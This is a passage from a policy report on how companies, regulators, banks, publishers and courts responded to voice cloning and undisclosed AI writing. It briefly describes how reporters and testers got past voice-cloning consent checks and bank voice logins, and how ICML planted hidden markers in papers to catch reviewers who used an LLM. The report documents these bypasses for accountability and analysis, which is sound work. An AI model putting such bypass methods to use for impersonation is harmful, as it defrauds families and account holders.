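Companies may instead be slow to update their rules because each one so seldom sees this fraud. In the 2026 survey, 7% of the organisations that had experienced payment fraud reported a deepfake attempt, compared with 5% a year earlier. The difference is roughly 25 companies against 21, so it may be chance. Since 76% of all respondents experienced some payment fraud, about 5% of the whole sample noticed a deepfake attempt in 2025. At that rate, an average company would notice one every 19 years. The rate could be too high because the survey's category includes "vishing", which can be an ordinary phone scam by a human voice, or too low because some clones go unrecognised. Impersonation of senior executives, the kind of fraud for which a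 cloned voice is most useful, became less common between 2023 and 2024. The share of organisations reporting email attempts fell from 57% to 49%.

Both expectations are partly right. A company that had encountered only deepfakes would have little reason to write a rule. But email fraud reaches about three-quarters of these organisations every year, which made it worthwhile to confirm payment requests by calling back. Callbacks also work against cloned voices, so employers were mostly prepared for them.

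Companies bore the loss but were still slow to act. After more than a decade of email fraud, they were adopting callbacks at a rate close to that of school boards. One reason is that the loss is often shared. Euler Hermes covered the energy firm's claim in full, Arup told Fortune that its financial stability was not affected, and in 2025 30% of the organisations that experienced fraud recovered more than three-quarters of the money. Another reason is that controls cause trouble every day and fraud only rarely. In the 2020 survey, 52% of respondents called email fraud controls challenging to introduce, compared with 16% for controls on wire transfers.

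The firm loses the money if a fraud succeeds, but an employee trying to prevent it may have to hang up on a caller who is nearly always the real boss. The Association for Financial Professionals' *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes a person who received an urgent payment request that appeared to come from a boss sitting in the next chair. Most employees can't check so easily, and they need to know that nobody will blame them for delaying a genuine payment.

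Company size matters, as it did for school districts. In the 2020 survey, 52% of companies with revenue under $1 billion had a fraud policy, compared with 64% of larger ones and 72% of large companies with more than 100 payment accounts. Smaller companies see fewer attacks but recover less when one succeeds. In 2025, 24% of them recovered nothing, compared with 19% of larger companies. The near-universal callback rate is weak evidence about firms with one bookkeeper, because 59% of the 2026 respondents work for companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. At those small firms, the second person in a two-person approval may be the owner whose voice the thieves have copied.

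## Voice-cloning services, banks and phone regulators

Families have no accounts department to set a callback rule like those that protect company payments, so their protection against cloned voices depends more on voice-cloning services, phone networks and banks. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, announced restrictions nine days after its launch in January 2023. A year later, the American phone regulator ruled on cloned voices 18 days after thousands of voters got a call that faked President Biden's voice. There is little sign that either step reduced cloned-voice fraud. Banks that let customers log in by voice seem to have moved more slowly, since a reporter's cloned voice still got past a bank's voice check in late 2024.

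### ElevenLabs' first nine days

ElevenLabs launched a test version of its voice-cloning service on 23 January 2023, advertising cloning from samples as short as five seconds (ElevenLabs, 2023). This report uses that launch as the emergence date because, although criminals had apparently cloned a voice by 2019, anyone could now do it free in a web browser. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reported that general access seemed to have opened only the following weekend. Counting from then would make the company's response about five days quicker.

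4chan users soon made a cloned version of the actor Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. On Monday 30 January ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". By early on 1 February it had announced that it would remove free users' access to the cloning tool, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio.

According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, the company blamed the abuse on free, anonymous accounts. It admitted that charging "won't always prevent abuse" but thought it would make users less anonymous. By 2025 a custom clone cost $5, NBC Miami reported, and a scammer posing as a grandson typically asks for about $5,000. The price itself deters almost nobody, because a scammer recovers the fee if one call in a thousand succeeds.

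Tracing customers is more useful, though it works only after the clone is in use. After the fake Biden call of January 2024, the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop found that the audio came from ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs traced and suspended the account within a week of the call, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). The company had a year's warning that its tool could be used to imitate Biden, because The Verge had used it in the week of its release to make a fake Biden announce an invasion of Russia.

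The other promises took longer. PC Gamer reported that the detection tool was due the next week, but ElevenLabs did not present its AI speech detection model until 20 June, more than four months later. The company had also suggested that users might have to read a prompt aloud instead of uploading any recording they liked. That would have dealt with the central problem, that people whose voices are cloned have usually not agreed to it.

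### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a test of six voice-cloning services in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each one, using publicly available audio. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that they looked for a technical mechanism that confirmed the speaker's consent or limited users to cloning their own voice. They did not count a checkbox where users promise that they have the right to the voice.

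| Service | What it required before cloning | What it knew about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | A $5 payment |
| Speechify | A ticked box | Name or email address at most |
| PlayHT | A ticked box | Name or email address at most |
| Lovo | A ticked box | Name or email address at most |
| Resemble AI | A phrase recorded live | A $1 payment |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Name or email address at most |

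Brookman counted two of the six services as having a safeguard. NBC Miami considered only Descript's even somewhat effective, because the researchers got past Resemble AI's live-recording requirement by playing a clip from a computer. But Descript asked customers only for a name and an email address, so none of the six combined a workable consent check with a traceable payment.

How well Descript's check works also depends on its competitors. The easiest way to fake the consent statement is to have a voice clone from another service read it, and in March 2025 four of the other five services would clone a voice for anyone who ticked a box. A company that adopts a strict check alone therefore loses customers without protecting many people, which is a reason for one industry-wide rule.

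ElevenLabs had proposed the spoken prompt in its first two weeks, but 25 months later Consumer Reports could still clone a colleague's voice without one. The company pointed to other measures, including customer screening and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. The block is useful against election hoaxes but does not protect private individuals, such as someone's grandson. ElevenLabs had reason to take election hoaxes seriously. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* tested six popular tools, including ElevenLabs, and got convincing clones of politicians' voices in 80% of attempts.

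One reasonable argument against requiring a live script is that people who have lost the ability to speak through accident or illness may have only old recordings to offer. ElevenLabs says its technology gives these people their voices back, and it could review their cases by hand, as it once considered doing for every cloning request. The late-2026 version of ElevenLabs' *Safety* page lists technical verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool and no equivalent check for its other cloning. Its usage policy, which ElevenLabs (2026) updated on 9 October, treats even a failed attempt at misuse as a violation. The policy also lets people report that someone has used their voice without consent, but they can do so only after they find out.

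### How the phone regulator acted in 18 days

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone services, released a ruling that calls made with AI-generated voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991.

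| Date | Step | Distance from the fake Biden call |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | Two senators press the FCC and FTC on voice cloning | 82 days before |
| 16 November 2023 | FCC opens an inquiry into AI and phone calls | 66 days before |
| 31 January 2024 | FCC chairwoman proposes the ruling | 10 days after |
| 2 February 2024 | FCC adopts it | 12 days after |
| 8 February 2024 | FCC releases it, with immediate effect | 18 days after |

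Fenwick's *Telemarketing in the Age of AI* gives the adoption date, and Akin Gump's *Sens. Amy Klobuchar (D-MN) and Susan Collins (R-ME) Express Concerns* (2023) records the senators' letter.

The FCC could act this quickly mainly because it wrote no new law. The 1991 Act already restricted calls to homes that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The FCC issued a declaratory ruling, which explains how an existing law applies. Goodwin's *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024) points out that the ruling did not expand the Act's prohibitions or definitions. The commissioners only had to agree that a computer-generated voice is artificial, and they did so unanimously.

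According to JD Supra, the November inquiry had already suggested this reading of the Act. The fake call made it urgent to settle the question before other states' primaries. The ruling came 84 days after the inquiry and 381 days after ElevenLabs' launch. Arguably, the formal rule had been in place all along, as it had for the platforms that applied old revenge-porn rules to deepfakes in 2018.

The FCC (2024) announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, but JD Supra notes that companies can still use them if they follow the Act, which generally means getting consent. Because the Act already covered prerecorded voices, the ruling added least in cases like the one that prompted it, where a caller sent the same recording to thousands of phones. It matters more for software that holds a conversation, because a defendant might have claimed that such software was neither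 a recording nor an artificial voice. The ruling also gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for suing.

### Did the ruling reduce cloned-voice calls?

Nobody seems to have counted automated calls with cloned voices before and after February 2024. NBC Miami reported in 2025 that there was little research even on how often phone scams use AI.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. A letter from Senator Maggie Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026), a panel of the US Congress, describes a police investigation in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, into dozens of calls in which criminals allegedly used AI to sound like police officers or relatives. One resident had paid $5,000. Local television reported the investigation in August 2024, six months after the ruling and in the same state as the fake Biden call. Nationally, Americans reported losing nearly $3 billion to impersonation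 scams in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. Those totals include scams by email and text as well as by phone, and most probably involved no cloned voice. They therefore can't show whether the ruling did nothing or prevented some calls while other scams grew.

The way the scams work gives better reasons for doubt. A criminal who pretends to be a jailed grandson is already committing fraud, so a further offence under telephone law adds little to the risk he faces. Many of these criminals are also abroad. Hassan's letter cites security researchers who found in 2025 that people with limited skill and money could convert their own voice into somebody else's during a live call. A scammer who does this calls one family at a time, so the calls lack the volume that would let a phone company spot them.

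The ruling may have done more to deter political hoaxes. The FCC fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, and he also faced criminal charges. Other consultants can be traced and could lose clients, so they have reason to take notice. Testing this would require regularly sampling automated calls and checking them for synthetic voices. But detection software is still unreliable, and it is probably too late to find out how common such calls were before the ruling.

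### Voice passwords at banks

Some banks let telephone customers identify themselves by voice, using software that compares the caller with a stored sample. On 23 February 2023, exactly a month after ElevenLabs' launch, Vice published *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), in which the reporter Joseph Cox played a clone of his voice to his bank's automated line. IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* (2023) reports that the bank was Lloyds, in Britain, and that Cox made the clone by uploading about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs. That April, the Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern got past her bank's voice check with a clone, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

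Banks had an earlier warning, though in that case the cloned voice deceived an employee rather than software. According to Hassan's letter, a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after a call that used a clone of a client's voice.

In November 2024, 21 months after Cox's article, a BBC reporter repeated the experiment for *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*. Several banks were still using voice identification, and the clone got through. The attack was also more realistic than Cox's, because an expert had made the clone from a radio interview the reporter had given, which a thief could also have used.

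Banks could point out that the reporters broke into their own accounts, so they already had whatever account details the bank asked for. A thief would have to find those details as well as clone the voice. Hearing a balance is also less dangerous than moving money, and a bank can demand further checks before a transfer. The tests show that a cloned voice can defeat this one check, but not how often thieves have tried it or how much they have stolen.

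The press tests do not show how many banks have since dropped voice logins. Outsiders cannot detect an unannounced second check without calling the bank again with a cloned voice, and reporters tested different banks at different times. Hassan's letter of April 2026 still listed voice logins among the systems that clones can defeat, but the press tests it cites date from 2023 and 2024. Measuring how long banks take to respond would require repeated test calls to the same banks, or a regulator asking the banks directly. Until then, the lag is known only to be at least 21 months for banks that still accepted voice logins in late 2024, and is unknown for the rest.

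The slowness is hard to excuse on technical grounds, since a bank can keep voice matching and require another identity check. Customers can replace a leaked password but not their voice, and many people have put recordings of themselves speaking online.

Bank staff can also intervene, although customers who think they recognized the caller's voice are hard to convince. Brookman quotes a Consumer Reports member in New York who went to withdraw $5,000 after a call about a grandson's supposed car accident at college. The teller said it was a scam, but the member did not believe her because the voice had sounded so certainly like the grandson's.

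### Rules for the cloning tools themselves

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that UCLA law students tested Speechify, one of the four services that had relied on a ticked box the year before, in July 2026. Speechify now asked users to read a script aloud, but its software did not check that they had read those words, and users could skip the script by uploading a file. Consumer Reports may have bypassed the same step in 2025, so it is uncertain whether Speechify's safeguards had improved.

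The students used cloned and ready-made voices to read out known scams, including a panicked grandchild asking for $5,000 bail, and no filter stopped them. They also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and produced the message that New Hampshire voters had heard 30 months earlier. The FCC had made sending that message riskier but had not made the voice harder to copy, and a plan that included cloning cost $19 a month. The complaint is an advocacy document that argues for punishing the company, but anyone with a subscription can repeat the test.

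Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation think an old law could also cover voice-cloning tools. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and they argue that selling clones with so little protection may already break it. The FCC also relied on an existing law, but the FTC would face a harder legal question because the phone law mentions artificial voices by name. To show that a cloning service is unfair, the FTC would have to prove that it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Immunity for users' posts looks as doubtful a defence here as it does for Grok's images, since the Consumer Federation argues that a cloning service creates the audio rather than just hosting it.

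In August 2025 Consumer Reports delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures asking the FTC to investigate voice-cloning companies and resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. Eleven months later the Consumer Federation was still asking for an investigation.

Voice-cloning companies have little incentive to act first. When ElevenLabs put cloning behind a paywall in 2023, it lost some free users but gained paying ones. A strict consent check would slow down every honest customer, while the money lost when a scammer impersonates a grandson comes from the family's savings. Employers, by contrast, bear some of the cost when their own controls fail.

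Hassan sent letters to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. She asked how many users each had banned for scams, how many attempts at nonconsensual cloning it had detected, and how many of those it caught only after the clone had been made. Those numbers would be a far better guide to whether the safeguards work than the date a company announced them. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards" (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). The other three did not immediately respond.

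## Employers and publishers on undisclosed AI writing

Scientific publishers wrote rules on AI-generated text within two months of ChatGPT's release, faster than nearly all universities. Courts could use existing rules to punish lawyers for citing invented cases. Readers of a journal article or a legal brief seldom check its references, so undisclosed AI writing can mislead many people besides the person who asked for the text. People at conferences, in consulting and in court kept submitting AI text they shouldn't have used, or hadn't checked, even after their institutions had rules against it.

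### Journals and conferences in January 2023

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main venues for AI research, was among the first to act. Vincent reported in The Verge on 5 January 2023 that ICML had announced its policy earlier that week. The policy prohibited papers containing text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, unless the text was part of the paper's experiments. Aarhus, the first university with a dated policy, acted in the same week.

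Two journal publishers followed later that month. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, announced that none of its journals would accept an LLM as a credited author and that researchers must document any use of one (NISO, *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT*, 2023). In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, Thorp (2023), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, banned all AI-generated text and classed violations as scientific misconduct. Becker's Hospital Review dates the *Science* change to 26 January (*ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*).

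| Institution | Rule | Date in 2023 | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | No LLM-generated text outside experiments | 2 to 5 January | 33 to 36 |
| Springer Nature journals | No LLM as author; document any use | By 26 January | 57 at most |
| *Science* journals | No AI-generated text | 26 January | 57 |

By Thorp's reading, *Science* arguably had no lag, because its authors already had to certify that their work was original and he thought text from ChatGPT was not original.

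Journals had reason to hurry because researchers had started to list ChatGPT as a co-author, as Stokel-Walker (2023) reported in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, and editors had to accept or refuse those papers. Publishers can also set one rule for many journals. Springer Nature added its two principles to an existing guide for authors, and Becker's reported that thousands of journals had updated their policies within about a week. But Taylor & Francis, a large London publisher, was still reviewing its policy when Stokel-Walker wrote.

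The rules conflicted. If a biologist had used ChatGPT to draft an introduction and said so in the paper, *Nature* would have allowed it, but *Science* would have treated it as misconduct. ICML would have rejected the paper if ChatGPT had written the passage from scratch, but not if it had only polished the biologist's own draft.

ICML clarified the scope of its ban on text written by language models only after researchers objected. A doctoral student in Toronto, quoted in VentureBeat's *That's so meta*, could not understand a blanket ban on a tool with legitimate uses, such as helping non-native English speakers. Within days, ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* explained that the ban covered only text "produced entirely" by a model. The conference's chairs wrote that nobody yet knew who owned such text or whether it counted as novel, and that less than two months had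 not been enough time to find out. They therefore chose a cautious rule for 2023 and promised to revisit it.

A conference can update its rules more easily than a school board because it issues a new call for papers every year. ICML's rule was weak on enforcement. The chairs admitted that AI text was hard to detect, planned no systematic checks, and said they would investigate only papers that somebody had flagged, using the procedure for plagiarism.

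ICML's ban may have prompted other conferences to act. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) mentioned ICML when it explained why it needed a 2023 policy on writing assistants.

### Conference penalties in 2026

By 2026 at least one big conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), allowed authors and reviewers to use an LLM if they disclosed it and remained responsible for its output. ICLR rejected papers without review if their authors used an LLM extensively and did not disclose it. Its organisers note that careless use often leaves invented references. These help with enforcement, since it is far easier to prove that a cited paper does not exist than that a machine wrote a paragraph.

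ICML surveyed its community before setting rules on LLM use in peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* reports that about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use an LLM to polish reviews they had written, and about 40% said they would be hampered without help with writing and might stop reviewing. Large groups strongly preferred each of two rules, so ICML adopted both, barring some reviewers from using an LLM at all and letting others use one to understand a paper and polish a review.

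ICML applied the full ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either rule. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 of these reviewers still used an LLM, in 795 reviews. Many people review for ICML in return for having their own papers considered. The organisers rejected 497 of these papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer had broken the rule. They also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews.

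The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but that figure understates how often people broke the ban, because many of the other reviewers were allowed some use of an LLM. The check also missed people. It relied on hidden markers that ICML had planted in the papers, which mostly catch reviewers who paste in a model's output unread, and the method was public for nearly the whole review period. The cases it did catch are well supported, because a person inspected every flagged review and the organisers did not use a general AI-text detector, a kind of tool that several universities have abandoned.

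These reviewers had agreed to the rule a few months earlier at most, so ignorance cannot explain the breaches. The organisers did not judge the reviewers' intentions. Some reviewers may have forgotten which rule applied to them, but it seems more likely that they were short of time and did not expect anyone to check.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a report on a computer system used in its welfare compliance scheme. DEWR had bought the report from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. It cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors. The Australian Financial Review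 put questions to Deloitte on 22 August.

| Date | Step | Days after the newspaper's questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Deloitte explains the errors to the Department of Finance | 11 |
| 3 October 2025 | DEWR publishes a corrected report | 42 |
| 14 October 2025 | Deloitte apologises to DEWR | 53 |
| 12 November 2025 | Government announces AI rules for suppliers | 82 |
| 3 February 2026 | DEWR corrects the report again | 165 |

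The use of AI in the project was partly disclosed. Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter that DEWR had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Shortly before delivery, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" its citations. Deloitte's letter does not mention consent for those uses. Completing references was a particularly bad use of these tools, because a model that lacks a detail may well invent a plausible one.

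Deloitte already had a rule that should have caught the errors. Everyone on the team had received training on AI, including the importance of checking all output against source materials. The firm gave slightly different accounts of what went wrong. In September it said that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an October apology to DEWR, the chief executive wrote that appropriate review processes "were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte, 2025). Under either account, Deloitte would have ranked among the better-prepared firms in a survey of whether employers had AI guidelines and training.

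Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the price of its report. Officials told a Senate hearing that the Department of Finance had learned of the errors from the press, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release critical of both the firm and the department.

The Australian government introduced a government-wide rule on consultants' use of AI 82 days after the newspaper's questions but 1,078 days after ChatGPT's release. The rule was part of a plan that Gallagher launched as finance minister in *Whole of Government AI Plan Released* (2025). The plan's *Appendix A* required that, by the end of 2025, suppliers on the two main panels of approved consultants declare any planned use of AI, with clauses for other contracts to follow in early 2026. The Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory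 Services Panel User Guide* (2025) shows that one of those panels had new order forms by November 2025.

The forms require the client to decide whether a supplier may use AI. If the client agrees, the supplier has to describe which systems it will use and how. Under a notice from the Australian Department of Finance, the supplier must also use only the systems the client has approved, check their output, and keep detailed records. The first duty would have forced Deloitte to ask the client about the citations. The duty to check adds little to what the firm already told its staff, but it gives the client a contract term to cite if nobody checks.

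The scandal was probably not the only cause of these clauses. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* describes model AI clauses that the government had published in March 2025, months before Deloitte delivered its report, and that buyers could choose among. After August, a question about AI became a standard part of hiring a consultant. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* discusses the new rules alongside the Deloitte affair, but a plan covering the whole public service must have been in preparation for some time.

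Deloitte may face consequences beyond the refund. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Senators also heard about exam cheating with AI at KPMG, another large consulting firm.

### Invented cases in court

On 22 June 2023, 204 days after ChatGPT's release, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan ordered two lawyers to pay a $5,000 penalty for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. American lawyers were already responsible for the contents of the court filings they sign, so Castel did not need a new rule in *Mata v. Avianca*. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination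 Cases* (2025) includes a similar ruling from eight days earlier, but *Mata* was the first to become famous.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but it didn't. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material.

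| Date of count | Decisions in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Lawyers account for some of the growth. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American decisions involving lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

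The totals measure how often courts caught invented citations and wrote about them, which depends on how many people use AI, how carefully they check its work and how hard judges look. Use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. If use grew faster than the number of invented citations, lawyers could have become more careful even as the cases multiplied. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs courts receive, and nobody knows that number.

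The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

A delay in finding decisions probably explains part of the apparent fall. Of the 2,334 decisions in the database, 1,390 are from 2026, including 117 so far from the fourth quarter. The other 944 are from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). About a quarter of the older decisions were therefore added after the year ended. If the third quarter of 2026 is missing a similar share, its true figure is near 500, and there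 was no fall that quarter. The fourth quarter's count is low enough to suggest a real decline, but it is also the least complete.

### What courts and law firms require

Courts have tried two remedies, penalties and certificates. Most penalties are small. Of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 116 included a professional sanction and 158 involved a payment. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. Judges have been harsher with lawyers who conceal the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

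A certificate rule requires anyone who files a document to state that they have checked its sources. Courts disagree about whether such rules are worthwhile. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher*, considered requiring certificates in all its cases but decided against it. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, required two years of certificates from one firm it had sanctioned in June 2026. That year a state court amended its rules to require every filing to include verification that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

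A certificate adds almost nothing to the duty lawyers already take on when they sign a filing, which is a fair reason not to require one. The argument for requiring it is that a line on the form may be the first that people who represent themselves hear of the problem. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American decisions in Vaquill's count, they have no firm to train them, and many cannot afford a lawyer. Courts have mostly let them off with a warning, which comes too late to help with that filing.

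Judges and prosecutors have made the same mistake. Charlotin lists a May 2026 case in which the Georgia Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order. In April a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

Law firms, as employers, have had an explicit duty since 2024, when the American Bar Association told managing lawyers in a formal opinion to set clear policies on the use of generative AI. A firm that banned ChatGPT but bought an AI product made for lawyers would still face much the same risk. Only 117 of the 587 decisions name the tool that the lawyer used. About half of those name ChatGPT or a related model, but 30 to 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found that legal research tools of this kind gave false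 answers 17% to 33% of the time.

A better rule requires someone to check every citation and quotation against the original source before filing, whatever software produced it. Like calling back to guard against a cloned voice, this works without anyone having to recognise the fake. Both checks depend on a busy person doing a dull task that nearly always turns out to have been unnecessary.

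## What predicts a faster response

Across the eight cases, institutions acted fastest when they already had a rule they could stretch to cover the new harm. Legal deadlines prompted institutions that had been delaying to act, and a reporter's question often prompted a company to act within days. Size, financial loss and the example of peers predicted less than one might expect. Eight cases are too few to prove any of this, and some of these findings conflict with research on how laws spread between American states.

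### The eight cases side by side

Each lag in the table starts on the date the case emerged. Unless marked otherwise, the lag is for the fastest institution known. A ">" marks a right-censored lag, meaning one that had not ended at the last check, and a "?" marks a date nobody has established.

| Case | Emergence date | First response | Formal rule | Rule in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written coursework at universities | 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 34 days (Aarhus) | 34 days; median > 153 days | About 33 months at St. John Fisher; others ? |
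| AI-written homework in school districts | 30 November 2022 | 31 days at most (Los Angeles) | 1,372 days in New York and Los Angeles; median > 3 years | > 3 years for most pupils |
| Sexual deepfakes of classmates | September 2023 (first case in world news) | About a month (Westfield) | 31 months (Radnor); > 30 months in most Massachusetts districts checked | ? |
| Platforms' own bans on sexual deepfakes | 11 December 2017 (first press report) | 46 days (Discord) | 58 days (Reddit) | > 6 years (X) |
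| Federal removal law | 11 December 2017 | 2,381 days (first bill) | 2,716 days; duties after 3,081 | > 3,200 days if the test is a fine |
| Payment fraud with cloned voices | March 2019 (first documented theft) | ? | None for about 65% of surveyed companies; > 10 months for the rest | ? |
| Voice-cloning services and phone rules | 23 January 2023 (ElevenLabs' launch) | 9 days (ElevenLabs) | 381 days (FCC) | > 25 months for a consent check at ElevenLabs |
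| Undisclosed AI writing | 30 November 2022 | 33 to 36 days (ICML) | 33 to 36 days; 1,078 for Australian government suppliers | > 3 years |

In six of the eight cases, some institution responded within 46 days. The lag before a formal rule varied far more, from zero to more than seven years.

Part of that variation comes from the number of institutions involved. Suppose, for illustration, that each institution had a 2% chance of acting in any month. About ten of 500 universities would act in the first month, while a single legislature would take 50 months on average. The legislature would also have about a one in six chance of still having no law after 89 months, which is how long Congress took. So the table can't show that Congress was any less inclined to act than a typical university.

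### Old rules and legal deadlines

Discord and Twitter applied their existing rules on revenge porn to deepfakes within two months. The FCC and the Manhattan judge in *Mata* also relied on duties that already existed. Congress had to write a new offence and a new removal duty, and took by far the longest.

Hingham is the best counterexample, because its school officials dismissed the deepfake complaint even though they had old rules to apply. An old rule can also delay a clearer one if a principal thinks the old one already covers the harm.

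The comparison is also partly circular. If an old rule counts as the formal rule, the lag is zero by definition, so institutions with old rules will look fast. A fairer measure is the time until an institution first decided to apply the old rule to the new harm. That gives 46 days for Discord, 204 for the Manhattan court and 381 for the FCC. These lags are still much shorter than those of Congress or most school boards, but longer than Aarhus's 34 days.

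Legal deadlines usually produce documents, such as the platforms' reporting forms under the Take It Down Act, but Illinois's deadline did not change Lyp's school policy. Deadlines also tend to come late. Illinois's fell almost three years after the Almendralejo case. A deadline speeds up only the institutions that would otherwise have taken even longer.

### Incidents and public attention

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the agenda a focusing event. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill was highly visible, and public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over cleanup rules. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less tangible effects and happened in an already polarised field, and Birkland found that it led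 to less concrete change.

The harm from the Taylor Swift images was as visible as that from the oil spill, and the first version of the Take It Down Act followed within months. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, counted 319 state deepfake bills between 2019 and 2024, with a surge in 2024. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. Cheap nudify apps spread at about the same time as the Swift images, so the surge can't be credited to the images alone.

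A fake nude at one school is much less visible. CDT's survey linked local cases to school policies, and Radnor and Goffstown both wrote bans after a local case. But Hingham did not write a ban after its case, and many schools with a policy had no known case.

Whether somebody has already prepared an answer may matter more. The oil spill broke a deadlock over legislation that Congress had been discussing for years. The FCC had already opened its inquiry when the fake Biden call came, while Westfield apparently had nothing ready. Preparation would explain why similar shocks led to such different delays, but the evidence is limited to a few cases and what reporters found out about them.

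An institution can also act before the harm arrives. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), worries from the 2016 election led California and Texas to pass laws on deepfakes before they had become a problem in a campaign. California passed two, one on pornographic deepfakes and one on political ones. The political law was set to expire on 1 January 2023, which is sensible for a rule about a harm that may never come.

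Congress also addressed foreign disinformation before sexual deepfakes. On 20 December 2019, 739 days after Motherboard's first article, President Trump signed the first federal law on deepfakes, which required reports on foreign disinformation and set up a prize for detection technology. The first version of the bill on removing sexual deepfakes came four and a half years later. Legislators may have seen the threat to elections sooner because they stand for election themselves, though national security bills also pass every year and are a convenient place to add a clause.

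General public interest is harder to assess, because the search interest that Xiao and colleagues linked to new policies partly reflected the date. An outsider's question to a named company is a more convincing trigger, as with Twitter in 2018 and Apple in 2026. But these examples probably overstate the press's influence, because a question that gets a result makes a better story than one the company ignores, as Reddit did at first.

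### Financial loss and staff capacity

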